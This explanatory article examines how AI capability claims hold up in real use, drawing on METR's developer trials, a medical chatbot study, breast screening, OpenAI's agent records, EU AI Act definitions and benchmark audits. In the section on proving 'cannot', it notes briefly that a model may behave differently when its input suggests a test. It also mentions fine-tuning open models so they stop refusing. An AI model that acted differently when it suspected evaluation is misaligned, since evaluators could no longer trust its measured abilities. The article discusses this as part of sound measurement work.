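A success rate from actual use doesn't show what people would have achieved without the model, so a field study needs a comparison. The main designs differ in where that comparison comes from.

| Design | What it compares | Strength | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People or tasks that chance assigns to AI or to no AI | Other causes affect both groups alike | People who expect AI to help may refuse to risk working without it |
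| Before-and-after record | One organisation at two times | Covers real work on a large scale | Staff, computing power or tasks may have changed too |
| Usage log | Different months or kinds of task | Covers very many real requests | Users choose what to hand over, and activity can look like success |

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports data from usage logs of Codex, the company's coding agent. In May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users asked it to do a task that would take a person over an hour. The figure shows what people thought was worth trying, but not whether Codex succeeded.

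METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on before-and-after records. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI over the same months, so this share depends on METR's judgment about the other causes. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

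*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining trials with staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time, because each measure has different weaknesses. Surveys need particular care because people can be badly wrong about whether AI has helped them.

### Experienced developers and early-2025 AI

Early trials of AI coding tools gave encouraging results. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that Copilot cut the time by 56%, but object that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

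Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial on real work. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Listing the tasks first mattered because some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts by making code longer or splitting work into smaller pieces.

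The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they reported their own working times. The measured effect was

$$S=\frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}}-1$$

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had forecast a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

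The simple averages showed a larger slowdown, 34%. But by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The figure measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, so it includes tasks on which developers could have used AI but didn't. In the screen recordings that the researchers examined, this happened on 16.4% of the tasks where AI was allowed.

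The recordings show where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

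- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The trial had only 16 developers, so it could not establish how much each cause contributed. The result also does not extend to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think AI could have saved a lot of time. The result became outdated quickly, too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that AI might have slowed him down during the trial, but that this was much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

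### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

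Neither result alone rules out zero effect. In a rough comparison, the returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by more than chance would usually produce, so AI probably became more helpful. But METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more helpful it became, because the developers' choices had distorted the sample.

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If she withholds the four tasks AI helps with most, even a perfectly randomised trial of the other six would measure a saving of only 10%.

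METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they struggled to say how long each had taken.

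METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit. Its data show a speed-up of about 6% overall. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gets 20% after adjusting for which developers and tasks were in the trial. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a large speed-up and does not present 20% as a best guess.

Other designs would fix some of these problems. If METR gave everyone the same tasks, developers couldn't withhold any, but the tasks would be less like their own work. If it assigned each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, developers would have less reason to pick tasks strategically, but even more of them might refuse to join. Higher pay for a shorter trial might keep more developers in the study.

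### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied people who mostly could not judge the answers they received, unlike the developers in METR's trials, who could at least judge the code. Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks discussed earlier.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted. Participants had to choose a response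 and name the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the people's and models' answers included at least one relevant condition.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
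| Participant, in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

Performance fell partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the relevant symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

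Accuracy fell further when participants turned the conversation into an answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this drop, because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer and participants named fewer conditions than the models did.

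The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people using a model. If the people using a model succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response, and the overall success rate was 43%. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task, so they were much worse at advising what to do than at naming conditions.

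Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while participants using that model succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did.

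The participants were not ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms either more or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the experiment shows that nobody can infer from a model's exam results how well the public will do with it.

### A screening trial that confirmed an ability

AI has also performed well in a large trial of breast screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, and Gommers and colleagues reported on the trial in The Lancet in January 2026. Two radiologists read each woman's images when AI wasn't used. In the AI group, software rated the risk of cancer, and a second radiologist read only the images with the highest ratings. Interim results had shown that this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

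Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. These percentages are shares of all cancers diagnosed either at screening or between screenings. Those diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The higher percentage came mostly from finding more cancers, with only a small and uncertain reduction in those that screening missed. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74 and missed 26. In a group of the same size screened with AI, a 12% drop would leave about 23 interval cancers, so screening must have found about 95 to reach 80.5% of the total. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial confirms that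 AI helps radiologists detect cancer, but researchers would have to follow the women for more years to learn whether they live longer as a result.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI tracks how often agents complete the work its researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, found that success varied greatly between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

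The success rate could have doubled even if agents' ability did not. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose they delegated only the two kinds of work just mentioned, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding. If monitoring rose from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any change in the agents. Publishing the rate for a fixed mix of tasks would remove this effect, though researchers might still pick easier tasks within each kind.

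Researchers at OpenAI presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to succeed at, so the figures probably overstate how well agents would do on research tasks in general. Selection had the opposite effect in METR's second trial, where developers withheld the tasks on which AI helped most, making AI look less useful.

The grading adds uncertainty. In a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and had excluded uncertain ones. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so it is unclear how much this problem affects those results.

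Success without help also leaves out much of what agents contribute. The September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save its user several hours. But a completed task isn't necessarily useful, and according to The Rundown AI, researchers complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". The amount of work agents do is also an incomplete measure. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

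### Checking, narrowness and steering

These studies measured different outcomes, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest some conditions under which an ability is likely to carry over into actual use.

| Case | Who checks the answers | How narrow the task is | What users can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Radiologists | One kind of image, one disease | Very little, since the software gets the images directly |
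| Medical chatbots | People who mostly lack medical training | Open conversation about symptoms | What to mention and what to ask |
| METR's first trial | Developers who know the code | Varied changes to large projects | Instructions, edits and whether to use AI |
| OpenAI's agents | Researchers | From monitoring to writing complex code | Which tasks to hand over and when to step in |

Having experts check AI output prevents some harm, but it takes time. The developers in METR's study could recognise bad code, but they were slower partly because they had to review and repair it. Checking is most useful when it takes much less time than the work, as when a monitoring agent reports a fault in a training run and a researcher can confirm it from a graph.

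The best evidence that narrowness matters comes from OpenAI, because the gap between 79% and 25% appears within one company during the same months. But the two kinds of work differ in more than breadth. For example, code for serving models has to meet strict speed requirements.

A user's steering can help or hurt a model's performance, depending on what the user knows. OpenAI's researchers can tell when an agent has gone wrong and correct it. Participants in the medical trial also controlled the conversation, but they didn't know which symptoms mattered, so the models often received less information than when they were given the full scenario.

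None of these conditions guarantees a good result. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. That task was also narrow, and experts also checked the answers. The Swedish programme's result may have differed because it used the software to reorganise the work, by deciding which images needed a second reader, rather than just to show radiologists another opinion.

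### Did the model fail, or the way people used it?

When a model with excellent test scores disappoints in a trial, the benchmark may have overstated what it can do. Or the model may be able to do the work, but people haven't yet learned to use it or organisations haven't adapted their procedures. A success rate or an average time alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but other data can help.

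| Evidence | If the benchmark overstated the capability | If adoption lagged behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts grade the model's answers to users' actual requests | Many answers are unusable | Most are good, but users ignore or misapply them |
| Logs of use | People use the model often and reject much of its work | People seldom use it or give it too little information |
| Training for a random half of the users | Makes little difference | Improves results a lot |
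| A stronger model for the same users | Improves results | Makes little difference until working habits change |

Most of the evidence on METR's first trial favours the first reading. The developers used AI on most tasks where they could, and they rejected more than half of its suggestions. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. METR's reviews of agents' patches also found that code could pass its tests and still be far from ready to use. But 50 hours is not long to change working habits, and better prompts or more computation might have made the models more reliable.

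The second trial can't show whether better models or more practice explains the later improvement, because the developers had both. METR could separate the two by randomly assigning the same developers' tasks to either an early-2025 model or a current one. If they now worked faster even with the old model, practice would explain part of the gain. But developers who already dislike working without AI might refuse to go back to an old model.

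The difficulty in the medical trial was that the models received a different kind of input than in the tests, which neither reading quite captures. The tests measured whether a model could name a relevant condition from a full description, and they had not overstated that ability. Adoption wasn't the obstacle in the usual sense either, since everyone in the three AI groups used a model. But the participants needed a model that could work from incomplete messages, ask for what was missing and explain its advice clearly enough for them to act on it. Doctors learn to do this when they interview patients, and a model that can't do it lacks a capability that medical advice requires.

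Researchers could test how much of the failure was due to the models by repeating the trial with doctors answering participants through the same chat window. If participants then chose correctly far more often, a better model could probably help them too. If they did no better, the problem would be what people can describe and understand through a chat, and a model with more medical knowledge probably wouldn't solve it.

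## Stating and judging a capability claim

In the medical trial, the chatbots could usually name a relevant condition when given a doctor's full description, but most people who consulted them about the same cases did not identify one. A headline saying the models "can diagnose illness" would be accurate only for the first task, so a capability claim needs to specify which task it covers.

### Rewriting a vague claim

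"The model can fix software bugs" leaves nearly everything open. The table fills the gaps with invented details and numbers.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version of 1 September, always in the same harness |
| Mapping | From a bug report and the project's code to any patch that the project's maintainers would accept |
| Domain | Bugs that users reported in 40 named Python projects from September to November |
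| Test conditions | One attempt, at most two hours and $5 per bug, with the project's tests but no internet |
| Success rate | 248 of 400 randomly chosen bugs, or 62% (95% interval 57% to 67%) |
| Checks | Every bug is newer than the training data; maintainers graded patches without knowing who wrote them; reviewers read 50 successful transcripts and found no copied fixes |
| Not covered | Other projects and languages, new features, and merging patches without review |

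An announcement could shorten this to one sentence: "With one attempt and $5 per bug, Model X produces acceptable patches for about 62% of the bugs reported in these 40 Python projects." The other details can go underneath.

Carro and colleagues separate a system's identity from its operational context. Identity includes the name, the version and whether the developer has fine-tuned the model. Context includes the settings, the tools, the budget and whether the tester used a chat window or an API. A customer who uses Model X in a chat window runs the same model under different conditions, so the 62% may not apply.

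The claim also applies only to the domain tested. If each project had supplied ten bugs and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, extending the claim to Python projects in general would widen the interval to between 54% and 70%. Even this wider interval would be valid only if the 40 projects were a random sample of Python projects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to acknowledge what they have left out.

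### Proving "can" and "cannot"

To show that a model can do something, a tester needs only one set of conditions under which it succeeds often enough. To show that it cannot, the tester has to rule out every set that the claim allows. If $C$ contains the allowed conditions, $\mu_c$ is the success rate under conditions $c$, and $\tau$ is the required rate, the two claims are

$$\text{can: }\exists\,c\in C:\ \mu_c\ge\tau\qquad\qquad\text{cannot: }\forall\,c\in C:\ \mu_c<\tau$$

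The invented result above supports the claim that the model "can" do the task if the required success rate is 50%, because the whole interval is above 50%. It is inconclusive if the required rate is 60%.

If Model X had fixed only 3% of the bugs, the tester would have shown that it fails under those particular conditions. A poor prompt can make a score misleadingly low, and the International Network lists several less obvious causes. The company running the model may be using a compressed copy or the wrong input format. Safeguards may be blocking some answers. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, even if its output doesn't mention being tested. The network recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies.

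To be supportable, a claim that a model lacks a capability must therefore describe how evaluators tried to elicit it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three engineers spent 200 hours trying 60 prompts, two harnesses and budgets of up to $50 per bug, and also fine-tuned the model on 1,000 similar repairs. Their best combination fixed 3% of 400 new bugs. This is good evidence that nobody will get much more out of the model with similar effort. It is weaker evidence about what a group with ten times the budget could achieve, or about methods invented later. The network advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and that record is most of the evidence for a negative claim.

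Sometimes a system's design shows whether it has a capability, without a search. An adder with an eight-digit binary output cannot return 300, whatever the tester does. A model that accepts at most 100,000 tokens cannot read two 80,000-token contracts at once, although a harness that feeds it the contracts in pieces might still produce a useful comparison.

### Capability and propensity

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Suppose a model writes a convincing phishing email in 90% of attempts when a tester uses the best prompt found, but in only 0.1% of attempts when the request is an ordinary one. Both figures can be correct, because the 90% describes a capability and the 0.1% describes a propensity.

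Capabilities and propensities need different tests. Someone measuring a capability searches for favourable prompts, but in a propensity test that search would change the propensity being measured. The tester should instead use prompts like those the model will receive in use, in similar proportions. Being better at a task also never hurts performance on it, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, an assistant will guess wrongly if it never asks for clarification and waste its user's time if it always asks.

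Many benchmark scores mix capability and propensity, since a refusal and a failed attempt both count as wrong. "The model does not help people write phishing emails" is a claim about propensity. It may be enough for a company that controls how people use the model, but not for one that publishes the parameters, because anyone could then fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

### Rare successes and rare failures

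How often a model must succeed for the result to matter depends on how the model is used. A model that writes a working attack program on 1% of tries would look very weak on a leaderboard. But by the pass@k formula, an attacker who can test each program and makes 500 independent tries has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one that works. A model that reads prescriptions correctly 99% of the time would still make about ten errors a day in a pharmacy chain that handles 1,000 prescriptions daily.

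Rare events also take many trials to rule out. If something never happens in $N$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/N$. A model that never succeeds in 300 tries could therefore still have a success rate of nearly 1%, which is high enough for the attacker just described. To show that a model misreads fewer than one prescription in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 error-free readings of prescriptions like those the pharmacies receive.

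The International Network recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. In an example from its guidance, the right measure for screening job applicants depends on whether the employer is more concerned about missing strong candidates or letting unqualified ones through. A single accuracy figure would not show which of these errors a model makes.

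### High-impact capabilities in European law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which incorporates the July 2026 amendments.

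This definition names no task, domain or test conditions. It is also relative, so a model could in principle leave the class without becoming any less dangerous, because its rivals improved. Read literally, it would exclude a model slightly worse than the best one, even if the difference was smaller than the margin of error. A regulator would have to decide how close counts as a match.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the pre-amendment copy on ai-act-law.eu, calls for evaluation with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't name any. It also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Computation is easier to verify than capability, but it is an indirect sign of it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so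 a model with 30 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens would need about $6\times10^{24}$, which is below the threshold. This estimate excludes the computation that a model uses to reason when it answers.

The European Commission can update this threshold. It can also designate further models, using criteria such as capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. This is a demanding standard, and few of the benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues had tested predictive validity.

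*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, includes one proposal for applying the definition. The proposal is to use principal component analysis to reduce scores on many benchmarks to a measure with few dimensions, which would then identify the most capable models. This would be less arbitrary than picking one benchmark. However, a general measure can miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens, so a regulator would also need tests of specific abilities.

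### The "capability to infer"

The Act uses "capability" in another sense when it defines an AI system, which must infer from its input how to generate outputs. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) interprets this as a requirement that data at least partly shape the form of the system's input-output mapping. The paper distinguishes five levels:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
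|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rules written by hand |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability |
| 2 | Which of several predefined structures to use | Automatic selection of input variables |
| 3 | The structure of the mapping | Decision trees |
| 4 | The way the system represents its inputs, as well as the mapping | Large language models |

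The Act doesn't specify which level is enough. This matters for banks, because the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, and many credit scores come from logistic regression. The Commission's non-binding guidelines accept that such models can infer but exclude some of them for not going beyond "basic data processing", even though Recital 12 of the Act treats inference as going beyond it. On one reading, the Act covers levels 3 and 4 but not level 1, and level 2 is uncertain. On another, it covers even level 1. Poretschkin adds that regulators have to examine the whole workflow, since software may have used data to choose the variables before anyone fitted the final formula.

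No benchmark could measure this capability, because it depends on where a mapping came from, not on how well the system carries it out. For example, a language model that gets half its sums wrong is at level 4, while a hand-written program that adds perfectly is at level 0.

### A company threshold

AI developers have also written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied those safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models.

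This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model cannot do something, which makes sense when a missed capability could lead to many deaths. But a company may then restrict a harmless model. The threshold also concerns what people achieve with the model's help, so testing the model alone can provide only part of the evidence.

### Official guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance for the technical staff who run automated benchmarks. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building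 assessments around their own goals.

The International Network published its guidance in July to complement the January draft. The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It doesn't cover propensity tests or studies of how much AI helps people. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still overstate what a score means.

Some of the network's advice also needs adjusting to the size of the test. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With 400 bugs, that would leave about 100 for the final score and roughly double the margin of error, from 5 points to 10. The network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. When maintainers have to grade every patch by hand, tuning on a few dozen bugs would probably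 be better.

### The price of an audit trail

Ganhotra wants a stricter norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team around the model, without knowing that some of the tasks were flawed or may have been in its training data. An audit trail would put that information next to the score.

He would apply the same norm to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an in-house coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how the company had vetted it. In the table above, the rows for the domain and the checks would be blank for this claim.

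The most obvious drawback is the labour required. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks. If each review took half an hour (an invented figure), the 1,430 reviews would take 715 hours. AI could do some of this work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that examines tasks one by one for problems such as hidden dependencies on the test environment. But in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers judged more tasks broken than AI agents and a researcher had, so people would still have to check the results.

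Publishing the trail can also damage the benchmark, because a list of the hidden requirements in its tests would help developers train models to meet them. While a benchmark is in use, its makers could avoid this by publishing their methods and error counts and showing the individual tasks only to an outside auditor. They could release the rest when they retire the benchmark. OpenAI has already stopped using SWE-bench Verified, so this concern gives it little reason to withhold its task labels for that benchmark.

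A second score that leaves out flawed tasks is only slightly less precise. Removing 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks would leave about 512 and widen the margin of error by about a fifth. Bias in choosing which tasks to remove is a greater danger. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Removing the flawed ones would raise o3's score, while flawed problems that only other models failed would stay in. To create a fair subset, auditors need to review every task or choose tasks for review without looking at any model's results.

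These costs seem justified for scores that companies use to choose products or that regulators use to classify models. They are harder to justify for a small research group comparing two training methods, because faulty tasks will often affect both methods similarly. Even a fully audited score applies only to the benchmark's domain and test conditions, so the engineering director would still need to try the model on the team's own bugs.
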